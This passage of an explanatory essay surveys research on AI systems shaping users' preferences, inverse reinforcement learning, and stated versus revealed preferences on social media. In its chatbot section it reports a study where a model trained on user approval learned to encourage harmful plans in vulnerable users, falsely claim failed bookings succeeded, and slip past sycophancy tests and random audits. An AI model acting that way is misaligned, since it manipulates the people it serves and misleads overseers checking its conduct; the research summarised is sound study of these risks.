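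total = sum, over all steps, of (how good that step is, as judged by some cognitive state)

The framework leaves open which of a person's cognitive states to use when evaluating a plan. Designers have to choose one unless the same plan is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious.

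The table applies them to Tom. It assumes that without the service he would watch woodwork every evening and keep his original taste.

| What the system maximizes | Its choice for Tom | A general weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by his taste at the time | Gossip | Rewards any change of taste that pays off later |
| Ratings by his final taste | Gossip | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Ratings by his initial taste | Woodwork | Can lock in a bad starting point |
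| Ratings by the tastes he would have had without the system | Woodwork | Can't help him do better than he would have alone |
| Ratings by his taste at the time, with no influence on his taste allowed | Woodwork | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Tonight's rating only | Woodwork | Still rewards clickbait |
| Ratings by one taste that the designer picks | Depends on the designer | Someone has to know which taste is right |
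| Ratings by all his possible tastes, provided none of them finds the result worse than having no system | Woodwork | May permit only inaction |

If the service offers poetry instead of gossip and every number stays the same, Tom rates poetry 2 at first, acquires a taste for it after one evening, and then rates it 12. Many people would now want the service to make the change, as Hayek's schoolteachers did. But each objective gives the same result for poetry as it did for gossip, so the designer can separate the two cases only by choosing which taste to favor. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling one of their examples, with the same mathematical structure, so that the influence looks welcome.

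In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system shows conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates the first exposure −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. From the third exposure onwards, his ratings add up to more than if the system had left him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly the objective of maximizing this total, because they add up users' reactions at the time of each exposure.

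They compare standard RLHF to judging by the final taste, since raters compare answers after reading them. The system can therefore get a higher rating by influencing the rater, even within a single exchange. If Tom gives only one rating, after his taste has changed, gossip scores 12 and woodwork scores 6. The woman who asked a chatbot about her quarrel was in a similar position when she rated its sycophantic reply.

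Judging by a person's initial desires instead can fail in two ways. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, even if he later begins to have doubts. Second, fulfilling someone's initial desire may change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

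Shortening the period over which the system adds up rewards doesn't solve the problem either. A service that optimizes only tonight's rating has no incentive to change Tom's taste to improve tomorrow's. But clickbait also earns a good rating tonight, and the harm appears only later, when users lose trust in the recommendations. YouTube explored longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

### Ten steps with a simulated recommender

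Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had tested the mechanism on simulated users. At each of ten steps, a user saw a selection of items, chose one, and then shifted their tastes somewhat towards what they expected the system to offer in future. Elster's fox similarly adapts its desires to what it can reach, but here the system controls what is within reach. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a system could get more engagement from them.

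They compared a recommender trained to maximize engagement at each step with one trained to maximize total engagement over ten steps. They then scored the items users chose by three sets of tastes: users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last set roughly approximated the tastes users would develop without a recommender.

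| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. A company that tracked only engagement would have recorded a clear improvement. Both systems moved users' tastes in the same direction, but the short-sighted one moved them less.

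Training on all three scores kept tastes much closer to where they began, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the long-term system. A system can be expected to do well on measures it was trained on. More usefully, Carroll and colleagues could estimate the shifts from records of what users saw and chose, without access to the simulated users' actual tastes. The estimates overrated the long-term system, scoring it 1.28 by initial tastes when the true score was −0.08, but they ranked the systems correctly.

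The researchers designed the simulation so that changing tastes would benefit the system, and they say that not every real setting has this property. The experiment therefore shows what long-term training does in settings that have it, but not how common those settings are.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar effects in chatbots. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The 128,000 opening prompts covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about a risky decision, and politics.

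Where users would reward harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful plans, agreed with extreme opinions and concealed its own failures. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also shifted towards harmful behaviour.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users would approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Checking conversations at random would also be unreliable, because a reviewer who read 50 of them would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no vulnerable user.

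The clearest case of a system changing what people want came from an attempt to fix a chatbot's harmful behavior. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users it had worked. The researchers added a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the lying. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, because it could still earn their approval if they no longer wanted the booking it couldn't make.

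In other respects, the experiment is indirect evidence about changing desires. The simulated users with personal problems already wanted to do something harmful, so the chatbot exploited that desire rather than creating it. The users in the conversations about risky decisions began undecided, but Williams and colleagues call the way they gave feedback unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so the study provides little evidence about slow changes over months.

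Both experiments are now dated. The chatbots were far weaker than current ones, and newer models may be better at influencing people, better at refraining from it, or both. Long-term training of recommenders continues with larger models. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a recommender against a learned simulation of users. Over ten turns, the recommender produced more simulated engagement than a 235-billion-parameter model without this training, but the comparison measured total engagement, not how users' tastes changed.

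Simulated users also change in whatever way the researchers specify. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) therefore call for studies of real people using AI in natural settings. The month-long trial of companion-like chatbots provides some evidence of this kind, since it left people more interested in AI companionship.

### Making the formation of desire the target

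Some researchers now argue that developers should stop treating changes in desire as a side effect and aim directly at good ones. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should improve people's well-being only within five limits on how it may change them:

1. It should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values.
2. The person should endorse the change when they look back on it.
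3. Their preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with a suitable baseline.
4. The system should not make them more mistaken about relevant facts.
5. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

These limits can distinguish some cases that the eight objectives could not. The fourth limit would protect Bob, because conspiracy theories are mostly false. The second limit would not protect him by itself, because he endorses the change once it has happened.

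Tom's case is harder. The baseline in the third limit can be what would happen with little intervention, but Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education. The service is allowed to give Tom a taste for poetry if we compare it with a poetry teacher, but not if we compare it with leaving him alone. To use a teacher as the baseline for poetry and not for gossip, we must already have decided that poetry is worth learning to like. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs further value judgements like this. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing desires come from addiction or discrimination.

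Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry about the opposite danger, that an assistant will hold people to desires they would otherwise have outgrown. In their model, a person's values follow changing social conditions, while an assistant pulls the person towards its picture of what they valued in the past. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up a fixed distance behind:

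lag = (speed of change / rate of learning from experience) × (1 + pull of the assistant / speed at which it updates its picture)

With the paper's standard settings, conditions move 0.002 units per step and the person's learning rate is 0.05, so the lag without an assistant is 0.04. An assistant with a pull of 0.1 and an updating speed of 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08. A pull of 0.5 raises it to 0.24.

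The assistant's estimate of the person's values trails their actual values by only 0.02 in both cases, because that gap depends on how fast the assistant updates, not on its pull. A developer who checked how well each assistant estimates its user's values would find them equally accurate, although one leaves the person three times as far behind. The person also has little reason to complain, because they and the assistant agree.

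Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting the assistant update faster, and weakening its influence whenever the person's values no longer suit their circumstances. The second remedy requires someone to know which values would suit those circumstances. In their model, fitting in with prevailing conditions also counts as a benefit, so the women who petitioned for the vote in Mill's time might have counted as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues do grant that resistance is sometimes morally necessary.

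### Which influences preserve the evidence?

A desire can still be evidence of a person's good after a system has influenced it. Other people have influenced nearly everything we want, so if influence alone disqualified a desire, almost none would count. Influence can also improve desires. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If someone like Bob gave up his theories in this way, his new choices would presumably be better evidence of what is good for him than his old ones.

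Likelihood ratios suggest a better test. If an influence would have produced the same desire whether or not the thing was good for the person, the desire is no evidence that it was. Suppose a teacher introduces poetry to a class, and 60% of the pupils who would benefit from it come to like it, compared with 15% of the others. A pupil's liking for poetry is then evidence that it benefits them, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. Now suppose a recommender can give a taste for poetry to 90% of both groups. It creates more poetry lovers, but the ratio is now 1 to 1, so their liking for poetry is no evidence that they benefit from it.

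This test looks at how an influence works, regardless of whether we call it education. Mill complained that women's schooling would have made them submissive whether or not submission was good for them. A good teacher, by contrast, gives pupils enough experience of poetry to find out whether it bores them, and lets them drop it if it does. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* asks whether people understand the consequences of their choices and can refuse or leave. Both conditions help preserve the evidence, because they allow people to lose a desire after a bad experience.

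Whether an influence on someone's desires is legitimate doesn't settle whether those desires are still good evidence of what is good for them. A friend who secretly puts anchovies in your pasta has deceived you, but if you enjoy the dish and start ordering it, your new taste is good evidence that you like anchovies. Conversely, a man might ask an app to make him keen on running, and it might praise him so much that he would be keen even if running were ruining his knees. His keenness is then no evidence that running is good for him, even though he agreed to the influence.

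A company could run part of this test without deciding what is good for anyone. It could randomly assign new users to two versions of its service, one that promotes woodwork and one that promotes gossip. If after a few months 90% of each group preferred whatever their version had promoted, those preferences would mostly reflect the promotion. If 70% of each group preferred woodwork, the promotion would not explain the preference, though an earlier influence that both groups shared still might.

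## Can these failures be corrected from behaviour alone?

If we know that a bow pulls to the left, we can work out what the archer was aiming at from where the arrows land. Some researchers hope to treat temptation and false belief the same way. They describe an error people make, work out what behaviour it would produce, and look for the goal that, together with the error, best explains what people did.

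### Subtracting the error

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a clear early version of this method. Most inverse reinforcement learning treats people's mistakes as random. But someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake each time, so an algorithm that models mistakes as random may predict the smoker's behaviour well and still infer the wrong values.

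Evans and colleagues simulated people who could differ in how much they valued each option, what they believed, how steeply they discounted later rewards, whether they foresaw their own temptations, and how randomly they acted. Their algorithm calculates how likely each combination of these settings was to produce a given record of someone's movements, and so estimates preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together.

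The simulated people walk around a small map looking for lunch. Rewards lose value with delay according to this formula, where k sets how steep the loss is:

perceived value = value / (1 + k × delay)

One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe. On the way she passes a doughnut shop and eats there, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Suppose, with invented figures, that k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the cafe is worth 12.

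| Option | Perceived value at the start | Perceived value at the doughnut shop door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut branch (3 steps from the start) | 6/4 = 1.5 | She has left it behind |
| Doughnut branch on the route (4 steps) | 6/5 = 1.2 | 6/1 = 6 |
| Cafe (6 steps) | 12/7 = 1.7 | 12/3 = 4 |

Alice sets out for the cafe because it looks best from where she starts. At the shop door she changes her mind, because she can have a doughnut at once while the cafe is still two steps away.

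An observer can work backwards from Alice's route to how much she values the cafe. She would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut branch if the cafe had been worth less than 10.5 to her, and walked past the shop if it had been worth more than 18. So although she ate a doughnut, her route suggests that she values the cafe between 1.75 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. An algorithm that leaves out temptation has to attribute her odd route to chance or to a liking for that particular branch.

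Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the cafe. Her route passes a closed noodle shop. If the algorithm has no information on whether Beth knew the shop was closed, its inference also includes the possibility that she wanted noodles, found it shut and settled for the cafe.

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the walker had accurate information and showed them earlier trips on which the walker had gone to the cafe. These people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who were given no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The three explanations they thought most likely were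 also the algorithm's top three.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, by Beth's route. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so. These figures are close, but the reported margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Agreement with people also shows only that the algorithm interprets behaviour as people do, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

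Later work extended the method to other errors. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues inferred goals even from failed plans by modelling people as planning a little way ahead, acting, and then planning again.

### Every goal fits the same behaviour

These algorithms can correct for errors because researchers listed the possible ones in advance. In 2015 Paul Christiano asked what we could do without such a list if we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. His "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to find any reasonable description of what the person wants.

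Christiano thought the problem was far from solved. To do better than a person, a system has to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and even a perfectly accurate model of that behaviour doesn't identify them. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

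Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person's behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and includes the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

Suppose a woman called Dora buys a doughnut every morning. At least four explanations fit.

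| Dora's goal | Her planner | What would serve that goal |
|---|---|---|
| To eat doughnuts | Always takes the best action for her goal | Bring her doughnuts |
| To avoid doughnuts | Always takes the worst action for her goal | Keep doughnuts away from her |
| None | Repeats the same routine whatever the goal | Nothing in particular |
| To eat healthily | Plans well, but gives in near the shop | Suggest another route to work |

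All four predict that she will buy a doughnut tomorrow. Most of us would take the first or the last seriously and dismiss the other two, but her purchases don't favour any of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the goal. Infinitely many goals therefore fit Dora's mornings, including a passion for stamps that she never acts on. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, such as when the shop is shut or her doctor has warned her about sugar. Whatever a system does on her behalf, there is a goal that fits her behaviour and under which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

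Ordinary preference learning seems to avoid this problem only because developers fix the planner in advance. The standard choice model is a planner, since it turns scores into choices. When 80 out of 100 people choose answer A over answer B, the model gives A a score 1.39 higher than B's. If we reversed the formula, so that people tended to choose the answer with the *lower* score, a gap of 1.39 in B's favour would fit the same choices equally well. We reject the reversed formula only because of what we already believe about people.

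### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right goal

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't exclude the theory that a woman who eats doughnuts is trying to avoid them and failing every time.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a goal and planner together fit Dora's behaviour, running the planner on the goal generates that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanation on which she has no goal is hardly longer, because it is that description plus an instruction to ignore goals. The perfect pursuer takes a program almost as short, because we can give her a goal that rewards whatever she does. Adding two minus signs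 to that program, one on the goal and one on the planner, gives the perfect failure.

The explanation we want is probably longer, because it has to state how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. Under the usual form of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in an explanation's program halves its starting probability, so an explanation 20 binary digits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

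This last part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody can measure the length of the correct explanation without having it. But the point about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the correct explanation were very short, its exact opposite would be about as short, so we could never use simplicity to determine whether Dora wants doughnuts or wants to avoid them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring only the goal to be simple favours the explanation with no goal, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the perfect pursuer and the perfect failure. If the goal and the planner had to be about equally complex, an explanation could still treat Dora as having no goal in some situations and as a perfect pursuer in others.

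### Objections to the result

People often infer one another's wants correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that an algorithm needs them too, because it can't learn them from observation alone.

When Armstrong presented the result in an online post, some readers thought the necessary assumptions were easy to find. One had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, and argued that a single example like this rules out the absurd goals. Armstrong answered that we can easily reject any particular absurd goal, but there are so many that to rule out enough of them we would have to write out the correct goal by hand.

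Another reader suggested having the algorithm assume that people are much better than chance at achieving their goals. Someone replied that human activity might be making a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would, through effects nobody yet understands. In that case, the algorithm would infer that people want a terrible future.

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that we need some assumption, not that we lack good ones, and Armstrong says in the same discussion that he wants to make inverse reinforcement learning work. The most natural assumption, that people are fairly good at getting what they want, is little help with the cases that matter. It rules out the explanation that Dora wants to avoid doughnuts and always fails, but nobody believed that anyway. It also favours the explanation that she simply likes doughnuts over the explanation that she wants to eat healthily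 and gives in, and we need to tell those two apart to know whether her purchases are good for her.

### Learning the errors from data

We could try to learn people's biases instead of writing them down ourselves. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small maps in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. A neural network learned how they planned, and an algorithm used the network to infer their goals.

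Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the algorithm knows the person's goals in some of those tasks, or that the person is close to rational. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner and then let it adapt.

The researchers measured success by how much of the available reward a person would get from a system that pursued the inferred goal.

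| How the algorithm treated people's planning | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they always choose the best action | 67% |
| Assumed they choose better actions more often | 80% |
| Learned it, knowing some of their goals | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learned it, with neither kind of help | 3% |

When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the version with neither kind of help predicted 72% of that person's moves on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. But a system pursuing the goals inferred by the first version would have obtained only 3% of the possible reward, compared with 89% for the second. A developer who chose between the two by testing their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

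Shah and colleagues cautioned that their neural network planned poorly, which hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the share for a perfectly rational person from about 87% to 98%. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so this weakness may matter much less now. But assumptions are still needed, because the theorem holds however good the network is.

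Those assumptions can also fail for real people. Someone may plan their finances carefully and their meals badly, so what we learn about their errors in one area may not apply to the other. And we can know a person's goals in some tasks only if somebody has already worked out what the person wanted there.

### What a wrong model of people infers

Steinhardt and Evans write that an algorithm can misinterpret a person's behaviour by making wrong assumptions about what they can do, what they know, or what they are planning. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting passwords, it may infer that they enjoy resetting them.

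When people follow long-term plans, a model that is badly wrong about their goals can still predict their behaviour very well. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy the work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the plan can predict every day correctly, but if small errors about the plan's details make it mispredict two days, it predicts worse than the model with the wrong goal.

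Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and leaves it until the last day. By the sixth day, an algorithm that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. An algorithm that also allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that attributes this behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A system acting on that inference might delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

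### How much do small errors matter?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads the algorithm to infer a nearly correct goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that the algorithm can infer a completely wrong goal even when a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. But the proof requires the person to deviate at precisely the actions the algorithm happens to observe, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

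The encouraging result requires a condition called log-concavity, which roughly means that as an option becomes more valuable to a person, their preference must not shift towards it and then away again. Under this condition, the average error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from a model of how they flew. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers replaced the assumption of a near-perfect pilot with a more accurate model of the players. This is encouraging for simple tasks, but the unknown goal was a single number, the pad's position, and what is good for a person is much harder to describe.

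Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They argue that Hong and colleagues' measure of error, the numerical distance between goals, can be misleading. A goal that gives tea 0.01 and coffee −0.01 is numerically very close to one that gives tea −0.01 and coffee 0.01, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two goals rank whole plans of action. By this measure, they prove that the standard models can't guarantee a roughly correct goal if their assumptions are even slightly wrong about how people behave, how steeply people discount the future, or how the world responds to people's actions.

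A loan shows why the discount rate matters. Suppose the algorithm assumes that people value a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today. A gain of 1,000 today followed by a loss of 1,111 tomorrow then has a value of about zero, so the algorithm could add this loan to the inferred goal without changing its predictions. But if the person's true rate is 91%, the loan is worth about −11 to them. This loss could outweigh everything they care about, and a larger loan would do more damage.

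These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show that a real algorithm would add such loans. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the goals the algorithm may consider could remove some of the problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also say that nobody will realistically eliminate errors in the model of the person, except possibly in very narrow domains.

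Earlier work, summarized in the post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the standard model can be wrong about how randomly people act and still rank plans correctly. It also gives an exact condition for a weaker kind of success, in which the inferred goal at least leads to the best plan. Given enough data and correct assumptions about discounting and the environment, the standard model succeeds in this weaker sense if people sometimes take every action but take the best one most often. This allows for occasional mistakes, but the guarantee fails if the most frequent action is not the best one, as with a smoker who wants to quit but usually lights up when there are cigarettes in the house.

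In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that an algorithm with an accurate model of a person's irrationality can sometimes infer their goals better than if the person were perfectly rational. Beth's detour suggests how this could happen. She reveals both that she prefers the cafe and that doughnuts tempt her, while a walker immune to temptation would go straight to the cafe and reveal only the preference.

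### Reading the traces

Addiction, false belief and adapted desire can each show in a person's behaviour when something in their life changes. But an observer can interpret each of these signs in more than one way, as three possible changes in Dora's mornings show.

| What happens | If the doughnuts were bad for her | If they were good for her |
|---|---|---|
| She starts taking a longer route that avoids the shop | She is protecting herself from temptation | She feels guilty about a harmless pleasure |
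| She reads a leaflet about sugar and stops buying them | She hadn't known what she was eating | The leaflet frightened her needlessly |
| A fruit stall opens and she buys fruit instead | She had bought doughnuts for lack of anything better | The stall is new, and she will soon tire of it |

Addiction can show up in behaviour as reversals, like Alice's at the shop door, and as attempts at self-control, like Beth's detour or the limits that most participants set in the phone experiment. In the model of impulsive use, a platform can also insert a break and see which users leave.

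To treat a reversal as a mistake, we have to assume that the person's earlier plan reflects their interests better than their later choice. This is plausible when someone plans not to smoke and then does, but less so when a woman plans to work every weekend and gives in whenever her friends invite her out. The behavioural evidence can also be missing. Alice doesn't foresee her own temptation, so she would see no reason to pay for protection from it.

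A person who acts on a **false belief** may behave differently after learning the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and believe that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If she still calls once she knows that his hand is weaker, she probably wants the money.

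This inference assumes that learning about the cards changed what she believed but not what she wanted. That is reasonable in poker but less so for the leaflet about sugar, which might inform Dora, frighten her, or both. The trace also appears only if people learn the truth.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that algorithms could do better by representing why people want things. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she believes it cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. The vaccine is then worth 6 to her. If she learns that it doesn't work this year, it is worth nothing to her. An algorithm that recorded only that she values vaccines at 6 would keep booking them, while one that recorded her reason would stop. An algorithm that recorded her reasons could also predict her attitude to things she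 has never faced, just as we can guess that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom.

This proposal would help a system separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means, which the standard fitting procedure can't do. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the proposal assumes that people pursue their basic values fairly sensibly given their beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

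**Adapted desires** can change when new options appear, as when the villagers in Andhra Pradesh came to want clean water. The observer then has to decide whether to go by the old desire or the new one. Armstrong's post describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button. Everything the agent will ever do is consistent with three explanations: the switch overrode what the agent wanted, freed it from a constraint, or gave it a new taste.

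If Nadia tried electrical work for a month and came to love it, we could describe her in the same three ways. Most of us would say the month had freed her, but we would be relying on something like Mill's view that people who have tried both options are the better judges. The same view could be used to defend a recommender that gave Tom a taste for gossip, since by then he has tried both gossip and woodwork.

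Often a person's choices will not change. Nadia may go on choosing catering for the rest of her life, and her record will then stay the same as Clare's. Even an algorithm that models temptation and false belief perfectly has no error to correct for in her choices, because the problem may be the desire itself.

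## What other evidence is there, and what can defeat it?

A friend who wanted to know whether electrical work would suit Nadia wouldn't look only at the courses she has taken. They would ask her what she wants, ask again once she had tried the work, and notice whether she came home cheerful or worn out. Mill's claim that desire is the "sole evidence" of what is desirable doesn't rule out this other evidence, because the claim is about which kinds of thing are worth having for their own sake. Once he had concluded that only happiness is, he could accept any evidence about whether a particular job makes a particular woman happy, including her own report. Desire also covers more than choice, since people can tell us what they want without acting on it. So even a strict follower of Mill has no reason to confine developers to records of what people choose.

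Other evidence helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as choices. If Nadia has lost interest in electrical work, she will pass over the course and, if asked, say she doesn't want it. Her answer adds almost no evidence beyond her choice, because the same adapted desire produced both.

### What people say they want

Some platforms ask users how interested they are in a post, or give them a button to see less of something. Few people respond, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use those predictions to rank posts. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms found that the predictions of at least one such model correlated with whether users stayed long term. Other surveys showed no such link, and there was no clear public evidence on the matter.

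Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what people engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets in the feed, which Twitter's algorithm ranked mainly by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

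| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour favoured it. Their answers about tweets in general also favoured it, but only very slightly. Their answers about political tweets conflicted with their behaviour, because the algorithm picked political tweets that they said they wanted less.

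Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from the answers by scoring the twenty or so tweets each person had judged (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and keeping the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore show them less disagreement.

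Milli and colleagues removed this problem by putting the less hostile tweets first when tweets tied, instead of choosing at random. The new feed had much less hostility and didn't show people more of their own side. However, the researchers chose this tie-break themselves, and no user had asked for it. The simulation also had only twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, and nobody used the resulting feeds. It shows what such a feed might contain but not how it would affect people over months.

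People's stated values are more general than their answers about single tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values in the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

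The posts people liked and reposted matched their stated values fairly well, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. The posts they replied to hardly matched, presumably because people often reply to argue. But X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This part of the analysis rests on only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch. Still, it suggests that a developer who relies on behaviour can do better by giving more weight to deliberate acts such as following an account.

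Asking people what they want can detect some of the damage from addiction, because someone answering a survey isn't in the middle of a scrolling session. It helps little with false beliefs, since a person who believes a rumour may sincerely ask for more of it. It doesn't help Nadia, or Tom, who now says he wants gossip because the service gave him a taste for it. Stanford (2026) describes a browser extension from Epstein's team that reorders feeds by users' stated values, and Epstein warns that such feeds could do little more than echo people's tastes.

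### Asking again later

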